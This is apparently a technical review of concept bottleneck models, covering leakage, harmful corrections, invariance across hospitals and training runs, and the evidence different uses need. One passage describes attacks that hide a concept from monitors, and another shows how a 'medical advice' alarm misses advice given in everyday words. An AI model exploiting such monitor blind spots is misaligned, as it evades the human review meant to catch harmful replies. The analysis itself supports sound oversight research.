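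Some errors can't be corrected because the relevant concept isn't on the list. In another version of the robot task, the list named six kinds of foot that appeared in training, but 40% of the test robots had one of four other kinds. Every foot concept was false for those robots, so the concepts did not indicate whether their feet were pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model identified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the others. When the list included foot shape itself, it identified 91% and 93%.

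### The argument that some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from this problem in a position paper that defends leakage. The first premise is that concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Asking a language model for a longer list doesn't solve this, according to the paper, because models built that way still predict less accurately than opaque networks. That is weak evidence of incompleteness, since poor detectors or a linear label predictor could also reduce accuracy. The premise doesn't depend on this evidence, though, since even CUB's usual list omits red.

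If the list of named concepts is incomplete, it limits how accurate a model that uses only those concepts can be. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability. The label predictor therefore needs another source of information about the image, and the paper's definition of leakage includes any such side channel.

The argument so far shows only that extra information has to reach the label predictor, not that it has to travel inside a unit named "black wings". A separate channel labelled "everything else" would carry that information equally well and could leave the named units free of it. So someone could accept every premise and still object to the kind of leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in the decimal places of named scores.

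Espinosa Zarlenga then defines benign leakage, which should do no harm. It requires each unit i to have a concept part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a person intervenes, and a residual Rᵢ, which does not. R stands for all the residuals together. As before, C stands for the true concepts, Y for the answer and X for the image.

Sufficiency means that the residuals hold everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts:

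I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Localization means that the concept part of each unit contributes as much about the answer as the true concept would:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where "−i" stands for all the other concepts and Ĉ for whole units.

Suppose there are four equally common species, each with a different combination of wing colour (black or pale) and size (large or small). The only named concept is "black wings". Given the wing colour, the image can provide one more bit about the species, which is its size. Sufficiency requires the residual to hold that bit. Wing colour also provides one bit, and localization requires the concept part to add one bit to what the residual reveals. If the residual encoded the whole species, the concept part would add nothing. The label predictor could then make its predictions without the concept part, and corrections would have no effect.

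These conditions compare amounts of information, so they don't guarantee that the name is right. Suppose the residual records the bird's size, and the "black wings" unit outputs 1 when the bird either has black wings or is large, but not both. Anyone who knows the size can work out from the unit whether the wings are black, so sufficiency and localization both hold exactly. Yet the unit's output matches its name for only half of the birds. The definition of benign leakage allows this extreme case, although the concept loss would rule it out in practice.

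### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the task loss that the model has after someone sets every named concept to its true value. With the best possible label predictor, this loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the true concepts and the residual,

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual. The proof therefore establishes sufficiency but not localization, and it assumes that a corrected layer consists of the true concepts plus a residual.

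The paper hypothesizes that localization occurs because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true wing colour in one place, reading it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. Some experiments fit this hypothesis, but localization isn't guaranteed.

The main experiment uses 22 of CUB's concepts, from 7 of the 28 groups. A strict model, trained independently, has only those 22 units. The leaky model has the same 22 plus 500 unnamed ones, and was trained with the new term.

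| | Strict model | With 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Average concept AUROC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Top-five inputs shared with a strict model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many both models shared. The 4.45 is the overlap between two training runs of the strict model, so the leaky model agreed with a strict model almost as well as another strict model did. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01.

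Without the term, corrections improved the leaky model's accuracy on the full list of 112 concepts but not on the short list. With it, accuracy rose as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts, and the leaky model was more accurate than the strict one throughout. Tests on four other concept lists, including lists for photographs of animals, objects and scenes, showed the same pattern.

This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but the defence holds only if the leaked information survives the correction. When a unit is a single number, setting it to 1 erases any information in its decimal places. On a list of nine animal concepts, jointly trained models of this kind started out more accurate than the strict model but lost accuracy as the corrections began. The defence therefore applies much better to side channels and vector units than to ordinary soft scores.

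Leakage isn't necessary for corrections to work, either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that models trained with penalties on extra information improved steadily with each corrected group of concepts. Almudévar and colleagues compared models on photographs of animals, where every model carried little extra information, and found that corrections worked about equally well in each. These results are compatible with the case for benign leakage, which concerns accuracy when the list of concepts is too short. If the concepts determine the answer, as CUB's voted labels do, the label predictor doesn't need extra information.

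### Whether the objections to leakage can be tested

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the common objection that leakage makes a model less interpretable is usually unfalsifiable when the concept list is incomplete, because critics don't say which definition of interpretability they mean. The leaky bird model did at least as well as the strict one on the field's usual measures.

The complaint is fair when applied to "less interpretable", which is vague, but more specific versions of the objection are easy to test. To check whether a "black wings" score also depends on the tail, a researcher can repaint the tail and see whether the score changes. Almudévar and colleagues' condition that a unit should encode only its concept is also specific.

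Another objection is that people can no longer work out a leaky model's answer from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. This reply confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. Twenty-two concepts may be too few to explain why a bird belongs to a particular species, but in the strict model, the 22 scores and their weights completely determine the answer, even when it's wrong. To calculate the leaky model's answer, you would also need the values of 500 unnamed units.

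The measures in the table can't detect this difference. As Klein's example shows, a unit can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to the tail. The average AUROC also covers only the 22 named units. The overlap measure covers five inputs per species and leaves out the other 517, whose combined effect can be large even if each weight is small.

The leaky model classified 73.31% of the photographs correctly and the strict one 47.61%, so on at least a quarter of them the leaky model was right where the strict one was wrong. Two models that disagree this often do not compute their predictions in the same way, even if they share four of their top five inputs. A large weight on "black wings" also does not show what that unit measures.

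Espinosa Zarlenga uses these measures because earlier work did, and doesn't claim that they define interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga also asks critics to state criteria that an experiment could refute. This is good advice, and several such criteria can be drawn from construct validity.

### A correction that moves the error elsewhere

Four months later, Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored a paper that shows a gap in the defence. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept to its true value can make a model's answer much worse, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like.

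Their construction uses the same imaginary birds. The answer is now a number, the sum of 1 if the wings are black and b if the bird is large, where b is greater than 1. Wing colour is the only named concept, and the model gets it wrong with probability p. One unnamed unit encodes size indirectly. It outputs 0 if the model's wing value matches the bird's size value (1 for large, 0 for small), and 1 otherwise. The label predictor recovers the size by comparing the unnamed unit with the wing unit.

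In an example with b = 10, a large bird has pale wings, so the right answer is 10. The model wrongly predicts that the wings are black.

| | Wing unit | Unnamed unit | Size inferred | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 | 0 | large | 11 |
| After correction | 0 | 0 | small | 0 |

Before the correction, the label predictor has the wrong wing colour and the right size. The correction fixes the wing colour but leaves the unnamed unit unchanged, so the comparison now gives the wrong size, and the squared error rises from 1 to 100. If the model misjudges the wings of 1% of birds, correcting them raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. In general, if the model misjudges a share p of birds and the correction raises the squared error on each from 1 to b², the average rises by (b² − 1)p.

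Localization holds exactly here, and the unnamed unit falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1. This shortfall approaches zero as wing errors become rarer, and the harm grows without limit as b increases.

The "as large as you like" result comes from the choice of scale. If you count wrong answers instead of squaring the errors, the correction does no harm in this example, because the model is wrong about the same 1% of birds before and after. It doesn't help either, which is still a problem because the correction is true.

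The training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends would also replace this construction. An unnamed unit that recorded the size would give perfect answers after every correction, so it would have a lower loss on the extra term. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiency and localization don't guarantee useful corrections, but it doesn't show whether the training method works. Verghese and colleagues tested that separately.

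### Correcting some concepts and not others

The training term covers the case where someone has corrected every concept, which few people would do. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people, some of whom could change a model's concepts. Those people classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two sparrows, and saw six concepts for each item. Out of 60 concept values, they made an average of about 7 changes for the emails and 10 for the birds. About a third of them never changed anything.

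People who could edit the concepts were more likely to change a wrong value than a right one, but they left most of the wrong ones alone. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds, where the concepts were easier to see. On birds, their final answers were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Since people chose when to make changes, the bird result doesn't prove that the changes made their answers more accurate. Overall, they did no better than people who could only read the concepts (83% and 82% on birds).

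Correcting only some concepts can do harm even if correcting all of them would help. Suppose an answer depends on the sum of two units, and one is too high by 0.3 while the other is too low by 0.3. The errors cancel, so the answer is right. Correcting only one unit leaves the sum off by 0.3, until the other is corrected too. This can happen even in a model with no leakage. An unnamed channel increases the risk, because the label predictor may have learned to combine it with the encoder's typical mistakes.

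Verghese and colleagues use "endpoint harm" for a rise in loss after all concepts are corrected, and "partial harm" for a rise after only some are. To reduce partial harm, they add a further penalty. During training, they set a random selection of concepts to their true values, then correct one more, and penalize the model if its loss goes up. They block this penalty from changing the concept scores, so the model can reduce it only by adapting the unnamed units and the label predictor, not by predicting the concepts differently.

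For the bird experiment, they drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 original labels and trained three models on each list. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose which of 50 concepts to correct, so they sampled 512 random orders of correction for each list and tracked the average loss on the test photographs from no corrections to all 50. They called an order harmful if the loss at any point exceeded its starting value by more than 10⁻⁸.

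Without either remedy, correcting every concept raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. After training on fully corrected concepts, correcting every concept lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the sampled correction orders still had a harmful point. Adding the new penalty reduced that share to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

The harm was small, however. With training on fully corrected concepts only, the loss at the worst point along the sampled orders rose by an average of 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. With the new penalty, the average rise was 0.0004, which is like lowering it from 50% to 49.98%. The 91.2% figure sounds more alarming than it is because the threshold of 10⁻⁸ counts harm far too small for a user to notice.

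But these are averages over 2,374 photographs, and an overseer corrects one case at a time. The 0.0054 average could arise if the right species became half as likely in 0.8% of the photographs and didn't change in the rest. Verghese and colleagues don't report how the harm was distributed across photographs. They also corrected concepts in random order, whereas a person would start with whatever looked wrong. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the results of different ways of choosing concepts varied considerably with the training method and the data, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

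In the bird models, endpoint harm, partial harm and the number of harmful orders all increased as the list left more of the species unexplained. So the short lists that make a side channel attractive also make corrections less reliable.

### Helpful corrections to units that measure badly

A correction mainly tests what the label predictor does with the new value, so whether corrections help is a separate question from whether a name describes its unit.

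As an extreme case, suppose a label predictor has learned from true concept labels, as in independent training, and someone replaces the encoder's "black wings" output with random numbers. The unit now measures nothing, but correcting it will help a great deal, because each correction replaces noise with the true value in the form the label predictor expects. Corrections will help more than they did when the unit worked, because there are more mistakes to fix.

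Something close to this happened with the robots. Their knees were too small to see at the resolution the model used, and the unit for "has knees" was right only half the time. Corrections raised the standard model's accuracy by about 8 points, and most of that gain came from correcting the knee unit, which matched its name least well. When Skirzyński and colleagues fixed the unit's weight at zero, so that the model ignored it, the gain shrank to between 1 and 2 points.

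The knee unit also determined whose corrections helped more. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model's answers about the knees were guesses. Swapping the two sets of answers for that one concept also swapped the gains.

Espinosa Zarlenga produced another example while defending leakage. An ordinary network was trained with no concept loss, so nothing in its training compared its neurons' outputs with concept labels. During training, the experimenter sometimes set 22 chosen neurons to the true values of 22 bird concepts and penalized wrong answers. The network learned to use those values, and corrections then improved its accuracy. But when nobody intervened, the neurons' own outputs predicted the concepts with an average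 AUROC of only 80.79%, compared with more than 93% for the models trained on concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the 80.79% as a sign of localization, and it is well above chance, but it would be a poor measurement of a concept such as wing colour.

A remedy can improve one property at the expense of the other. In the bird experiment of Verghese and colleagues, training on fully corrected concepts removed the endpoint harm but increased the squared error of the concept scores from 0.141 to 0.156. Their own penalty reduced the error to 0.146, which was still slightly worse than with no remedy.

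Conversely, a unit may measure its concept perfectly while correcting it barely changes the answer, because the answer depends little on the concept. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections had only minor effects on their two datasets of simple objects. The named concepts there were weak predictors of the target, so the small effects are not evidence that the units were misnamed.

Other interventions have the same limitation. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) enters deliberately wrong concept values as well as right ones, because a model that uses its concepts should perform worse when they are wrong. This is useful for detecting models that ignore their concepts, but the paper describes the result as responsiveness, not a measurement of leakage. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) sets a text model's most influential concept units to zero and compares the effect with that of zeroing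 random ones. It states that a large difference shows the model relies on those units but doesn't prove that each one is a clean concept.

Entering the model's own answers, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, comes closer to testing the unit itself. If replacing a score of 0.93 with a plain "present" changes the prediction, the label predictor was using something in the score besides the presence of the concept. This could be leaked information about the species or just the unit's uncertainty, and the test can't distinguish between them. It also can't detect a "black wings" unit that responds to the tail and outputs exactly 0 or 1, because entering that unit's own answer changes nothing.

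## Whether a concept unit keeps its meaning across data, groups and training runs

Most trained networks give the same image the same score every time, so repeating a measurement on the same image does not test a concept unit's reliability. Testing it requires a small change, such as a second X-ray of the same knee, a noisier camera or another training run. Measurement invariance is the related question of whether a score means the same thing in different groups or settings.

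### Equal accuracy, different readings

Let S be a unit's score, C the concept's true value and G the group or setting. The unit is invariant if, for every value c and every group g,

P(S | C = c, G = g) = P(S | C = c).

The bone-spur unit's scores should have the same distribution at every hospital among knees with bone spurs, and also among knees without them. A unit that met Almudévar and colleagues' condition of encoding only its concept would be invariant across all groups, because any information about the group in its score has to come from the image.

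Suppose two hospitals each send 200 X-rays, half of them with spurs. Hospital A's machine makes edges look sharper, which raises every spur score a little. With a fixed threshold, the (invented) results are:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Spurs marked "present" | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Clear knees marked "absent" | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| "Absent" results that are wrong | 12.5% | 25% |

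A radiologist who trusts the unit's "absent" output will miss 10 spurs at Hospital A and 30 at Hospital B, a difference that comparing accuracies would not reveal. With soft scores, invariance can fail even when accuracy is perfect. If spurs score 0.9 at one hospital and 0.7 at the other, a threshold of 0.5 counts both as present, but a linear label predictor that gives the unit a weight of 2 will grade the same knee 0.4 points higher at the first hospital.

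A difference in average scores doesn't prove a failure, because one hospital may see more spurs than another. The label also has to record enough detail. If older patients have larger spurs and the label records only "present", a unit that correctly responds to size will appear to break invariance between age groups.

An invariant unit can still give the wrong probability. Suppose Hospital A's detection rates held everywhere, so that the unit was invariant. Then 75% of its "present" results would be right where half of all knees have spurs, but only 25% would be right where a tenth do. Someone who reads the score as a measurement of the image needs invariance, while someone who reads it as the chance of a spur needs it recalibrated for each hospital.

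### Familiar parts in new combinations

*SUB* (2025) tests whether units for bird attributes still work when the attributes appear in unfamiliar combinations. It uses generated pictures in which a new attribute replaces one the bird would normally have. On ordinary CUB photographs, the concept models were up to 96.7% accurate. On the generated pictures, the best of them, a concept embedding model, detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time. Human annotators detected it 94.0% of the time, so the pictures were clear enough.

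The drop from 96.7% to 45.7% probably overstates the change, because every generated picture contains the new attribute, whereas a unit can be right about most CUB photographs just by giving low scores. But 45.7% is still a poor detection rate. The models may again be inferring concepts from the species, which stops working when a bird has an attribute its species lacks. This would help explain why, on CUB's own photographs, the best models matched the labels for these attributes much more often than human annotators, who matched them only 79.4% of the time.

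### Leakage poisoning

A radiologist can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses a model, so a person might be able to compensate for bad images by correcting the model's concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that these corrections work much less well in models that let extra information past the named concepts.

The reason is that a correction replaces only part of what the label predictor receives. In a concept embedding model, correcting "black wings" to "present" selects the vector c⁺, but the network has still computed c⁺ from the noisy image. The vector can therefore be unlike any that the label predictor received in training. A side channel has the same problem because the correction doesn't change it. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage requires the extra information to survive a correction, but when the image is noisy,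 the information that survives harms the label prediction.

The researchers added "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. They then corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts until every concept had its true value. The table gives task accuracy with all concepts corrected, averaged over three training runs. The post-hoc model adds concepts and a side channel to a network that has already learned the task.

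| Dataset | Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | Plain CBM | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | Post-hoc, with side channel | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | Plain CBM | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | Concept embedding model | 90.6% | 75.3% |

The plain CBM's results are identical by construction, since correcting all of its single-number units leaves no information from the image. Before any corrections, noise reduced its accuracy on birds from 71.0% to 14.4%, so the identical results don't show that its units cope with noise. Correcting a fifth of the concept groups raised accuracy to 38.3%, and correcting two-fifths raised it to 77.6%. In the user studies by Bogani and colleagues, people changed at most about a sixth of the concept values, so 38.3% is closer to what an overseer could expect.

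Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections, which they call bounded intervenability. For any kind of input, after someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts and doesn't see the image.

### Turning the extra information down

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information when it helps and drop it when it may do harm. Each concept has a pair of fixed vectors, the same for every image, and a pair of residual vectors that the network computes from the image. The model combines them as

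vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual vector,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.99 the residual keeps 92% of its size, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.6 only 3%. This works because noise made the models' concept predictions less certain. That is itself a failure of invariance between clean and noisy images, though a reasonable one, since a noisy image is weaker evidence.

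During training, MixCEM also drops residuals at random and uses an extra loss to penalize wrong answers predicted from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone. After training, the researchers adjust p on held-out data so that it better reflects how often the concept is present.

On animal photographs with only nine named concepts, MixCEM reached 98.0% accuracy on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones once all corrections had been made. Its lead over a concept embedding model on the noisy images reached about 48 percentage points. It also did better on blurred, shrunk or rotated images. Without corrections, its accuracy on the noisy animal images was only 16.7%.

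The remedy depends on the model being uncertain, so if a unit were confidently wrong on a new kind of image, the residual would keep nearly its full size. The researchers also point out that people can't correct a concept if the noise has made it unreadable to them as well as to the model.

In another test, the background of each training photograph depended on the species. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appeared on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in the test. MixCEM was more accurate than the other models on the new backgrounds with 22 named concepts, but plain CBMs and models with fixed vectors did better than MixCEM with all 112 concepts and no corrections. The researchers suggest that fixed vectors keep information about the background from reaching the label predictor.

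These experiments mainly measured the models' answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the units kept their meanings. MixCEM responded well to corrections even when the researchers set the weight on its concept loss to zero, so that its scores were no longer directly trained to match their names.

### Small changes to the image

An attacker can also search for the input change that does the most harm. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) was the first systematic study of such attacks on CBMs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the study's three attacks: one removes a concept from the model's predictions, another adds one, and the third does both, all without changing the final answer. An attacker could remove "bone spurs" from a report that still grades the knee as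 severe, and anyone monitoring only the grades would miss it. The 2022 study also proposes training the model on attacked images as a defence.

The attacks are weak evidence against concept units in particular because, as Knab and colleagues note, CBMs largely inherit this fragility from the image networks they use. The attacks also search for the worst case, so they don't measure how much a score would vary between two routine X-rays of the same knee, which is what a psychologist would mean by reliability.

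Published judgements of robustness also depend on the kind of change tested. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs and credit only two with robustness to perturbations. One of the two is the concept embedding model, but in the noise experiments its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.1% to 32.9% before any corrections.

### Training the same model twice

Networks start training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed usually has little effect on average performance. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the plain bird model's average concept AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.14 percentage points across three seeds. But runs with similar averages can still disagree on many individual photographs. If two runs each score a concept correctly in 95% of photographs, they could make the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 10% of the photographs.

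To look for differences inside the models, Raman and colleagues represented each concept by a vector (in a concept embedding model, the average over training images that contain the concept) and listed its three nearest neighbours among the other concepts. If the neighbours of "black wings" are "black tail", "black back" and "black crown" in one run, and only "black tail" remains on the list in the next, the overlap is one third. Stability is the average overlap across concepts and pairs of runs.

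Concept embedding models and vectors taken from ordinary networks with linear probes both had low stability on CUB and on the drawn shapes of dSprites. The concept vectors' neighbours also changed when the researchers flipped 1% of the concept labels and added noise to the images. In a simpler test, each handwritten digit always had its own colour, so the vectors for a digit and its colour should have been closest to each other. This failed for 13% of the concepts in the concept embedding model and for none with the probes.

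This shows that the relations between vectors can change from run to run, but it doesn't show that the scores change. A vector's three nearest neighbours can also change because of small differences in distance, especially on dSprites, where the concepts are only weakly related. A direct test would give the same photographs to models trained from several seeds and compare each unit's scores on each photograph. It would also repaint the birds' tails and compare how much each run's "black wings" score changed, since Klein's equally accurate probes differed greatly in their response to irrelevant edits.

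A model's internals can also keep changing within a single training run. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, an ordinary language model for code. For the 16 elements whose grammar fixes what comes next, the model's errors in predicting it stopped falling within the first 4% of training. But for all 169, the set of neurons that responded most strongly was still changing at the end of training. Removing the early-identified neurons from the final model did no more detectable harm than removing random ones.

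In a concept layer, the labels fix each unit's name, so "black wings" can't move to another unit. But the features that feed the unit could still change with further training, which is a reason to repeat validity tests afterward.

### Readings with a stated error

To say that a unit's meaning has changed, an evaluator needs to know how much its readings vary when nothing important has changed. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a way to estimate this variation for neurons in a language model.

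The method starts by specifying a population of prompts. For a "for" loop, Wilam listed what else can vary in the code, including variable names, nesting, length and nearby statements, and measured how often each option occurs in 253,398 Python files. A program then generated prompts in which the options occur at roughly the same rates. Set A contains real "for" loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Set C is ordinary code, which shows how each neuron normally behaves.

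Each activation x becomes

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position in the code. The profile is the average z on set A minus the average on set B, with one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to a loop, over and above the word "for", by twice its ordinary variation.

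Wilam generated sets A and B twice, with the same basic code structures but new surroundings, and compared the two profiles by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same pattern. The noise unit is

d = √(2 × (1 − cosine)).

The median cosine was 0.986, so d was about 0.17. Wilam expresses any other difference between profiles as a multiple of d.

Nine checks come before any use of the profiles. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, which should shrink the profiles to almost nothing. The real profiles were typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. Another changes the mix of prompts, for example by giving more weight to long ones. This typically moved a profile by 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of 188 profiles stayed within one unit. So even a repeatable profile applies only to the population of prompts it was measured on.

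Ordinary probes could not detect changes of this kind. From the first saved checkpoint onwards, they distinguished set A from set B with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%, which was too close to the maximum to reflect the continuing changes in the profiles.

To test a "black wings" unit, an evaluator could compare its average score on birds with black wings and on birds with pale wings but black elsewhere, using the same mix of poses, lighting and backgrounds for both. Suppose the averages differ by 4.0 times the score's ordinary standard deviation in forest photographs and by 3.1 times on beaches. If new draws of forest photographs typically changed this difference by 0.2, the drop of 0.9 would be 4.5 times the noise. The evaluator could compare hospitals or training runs in the same way.

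Applying the method to a concept layer is still only a proposal, and it would need some changes. A cosine needs a long list of numbers, so it could compare whole layers or vector units but not single scores. Two draws would also be too few to estimate the noise in a single score well. Photographs are harder to control than code, where a program can check that each prompt contains a real loop. Wilam's noise unit is too small for some purposes, because the two draws share their basic structures. Wilam has tested the method on only one model and one programming language.

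### Groups of people

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether concept units are invariant across groups of people. Knab and colleagues discuss reliability under noisy inputs, poor annotations and shifts in the data, and find no framework that covers all three, but they don't discuss differences between groups. For the knee model, there is therefore no evidence on whether patients with the same spurs get the same distribution of scores regardless of sex or age.

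Results for probes and labels, though not for concept units themselves, give reason to expect that some units will not keep their meaning across groups. Changing a person's gender in a biography changed the output of Klein's occupation probes, and language models' labelling errors varied with whether the speaker was a refugee or a host.

The basic test isn't difficult if the data include each patient's group. If there are 100 knees with spurs from each of two groups, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The test would then probably detect a shift of 0.05. Testing ten units, each on knees with its concept and on knees without it, takes 20 such tests, and about one of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

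Finding the concept's true value is harder. If radiologists overlook small spurs more often in women, they will record those knees as clear. A unit trained on these readings could give the same knees low scores and appear invariant when tested against them. To find the error, the evaluator would need an independent measurement, such as a CT scan of the same knee.

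## Which tests to require before oversight relies on concept labels

A "bone spurs" score has at least four possible uses. A radiologist might read it as a reason for the knee's grade, or correct it and accept the new grade. A hospital might send every X-ray with a high score to a specialist. The manufacturer might cite the unit when arguing to a regulator that the grader is safe. If validity belongs to a particular use of a score, as Kane held, then evidence for one use doesn't automatically support another.

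If the second decimal place of the score reveals the patient's age, the score is a weaker explanation, because the label predictor may be using age. An alarm set at 0.5 is unaffected as long as every knee with a spur scores above 0.5 and every other knee scores below it. Corrections can work well even with a unit that detects nothing, as they did with the robots' knees, but an alarm on such a unit would be useless.

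### Four uses and the evidence they need

The table synthesizes the evidence on concept units and is not a published standard. "Likely nuisances" are attributes that usually accompany the concept in the training data.

| Use | Claim the user relies on | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the concept as an explanation | The input shows the concept, the score reflects little else, and the answer depended on it | Agreement with raters who did not label the training data; edits to likely nuisances that barely move the score; changes to the unit that move the answer as expected, with any side channel accounted for |
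| Correcting the concept | Entering the true value improves the answer, or at least does no harm | Trials of one or two corrections at a time, chosen as users would choose them, on the kinds of input where users will need them; the share of cases made worse, and by how much |
| Raising an alarm | The score crosses the threshold whenever the concept is present | Miss and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, reported separately for cases with and without each likely nuisance |
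| Citing the concept in a safety case | The claims above that the case depends on hold in all the conditions it covers | The tests for those claims, repeated in each condition and after retraining, on examples the developers have not seen |

Testing every possible set of corrections is rarely feasible. In an experiment with five named concepts, Verghese and colleagues could check all 32 combinations and all 120 orders of correction. Without special training, 84% of the orders made the answer worse at some point. A complete check is impossible with 50 concepts, but testing all 50 single corrections and 1,225 pairs is not. People in the decision-support studies changed about one value per item on average, so these tests would cover much of what they did. The pairs should include closely related concepts because, as Verghese and colleagues point out, correcting only one of them can give the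 label predictor a combination unlike any in its training data, even when the concept list is complete.

### An alarm for medical advice

Suppose a company wants a person to review every reply in which its chat assistant gives medical advice. The assistant's language model has a unit named "medical advice", and the company sends a reply to a reviewer when the unit's score passes a threshold. Most medical advice contains clinical terms such as drug names and diagnoses, but some doesn't, for example "skip the little white pills for a week and see how you feel".

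The company tests two versions of the unit on 10,000 labelled replies. One version responds mainly to clinical vocabulary, and the other responds to the advice itself. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of reply | Number | Flagged by vocabulary version | Flagged by advice version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with clinical terms | 950 | 931 | 855 |
| Advice in everyday words | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Clinical terms, no advice | 100 | 40 | 5 |
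| Neither | 8,900 | 9 | 44 |

The vocabulary version classifies 98.9% of the replies correctly, and the advice version 98.5%. The vocabulary version also catches more of the advice (93.6% against 90%), and each version raises 49 false alarms. Based on these totals, the company would choose the vocabulary version, but that version misses nine in ten pieces of advice given in everyday words.

Suppose the assistant then gains a new group of users, and half of its medical advice is now in everyday words. If nothing else changes, the vocabulary version catches only 540 of every 1,000 pieces of advice, while the advice version still catches 900. Nine in ten replies contain no advice, so even an alarm that never went off would be 90% accurate. The vocabulary version is right about nearly all of those replies, so its accuracy falls only to 94.9%.

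Reporting the miss rate separately for advice without clinical terms would have revealed the problem before the new users arrived. The company might want to show that the alarm misses less than 5% of such advice. If the true miss rate were 5%, the alarm would catch 59 examples in a row only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 catches without a miss would be reasonable evidence. Only one reply in 200 in the original test set was of this type, so finding 59 by random sampling would mean labelling about 11,800 replies. Writing the examples would take much less work.

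Invented replies may not resemble real ones, though. The company could instead take real advice that contains clinical terms, reword it without them, and have people confirm that the advice is the same. It should also test for false alarms by adding clinical terms to replies that give no advice, since reviewers who get too many false alarms may stop paying attention.

An alarm could miss many texts that contain its concept if it were as sensitive to its nuisance as one of the accurate "service" probes in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, whose score moved by 0.83 of the gap when the opinion of the food changed. Suppose the alarm's score averages 0 without the concept and 1 with it, half the texts in each group have the nuisance, and the threshold is 0.5. If the nuisance shifts both groups equally, texts with the concept average about 1.4 when the nuisance is present and about 0.6 when it is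 absent. Ordinary variation could then put many of the texts that have the concept but not the nuisance below the threshold.

### Whether concepts helped people decide

Studies by Bogani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reading or correcting concepts improves decisions. They randomly assigned people recruited online to four groups. One group worked without help, one saw only the model's answer, one also saw the model's six concepts, and one could also edit those concepts. The final samples were 363 people in the email study and 342 in the sparrow study. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, and nobody received feedback.

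| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Birds: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the email task, all three groups that received help did better than the unaided group. On the bird task, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than it. This doesn't show that seeing concepts helps more than seeing the answer alone, because the aided groups did not differ significantly from one another on either task.

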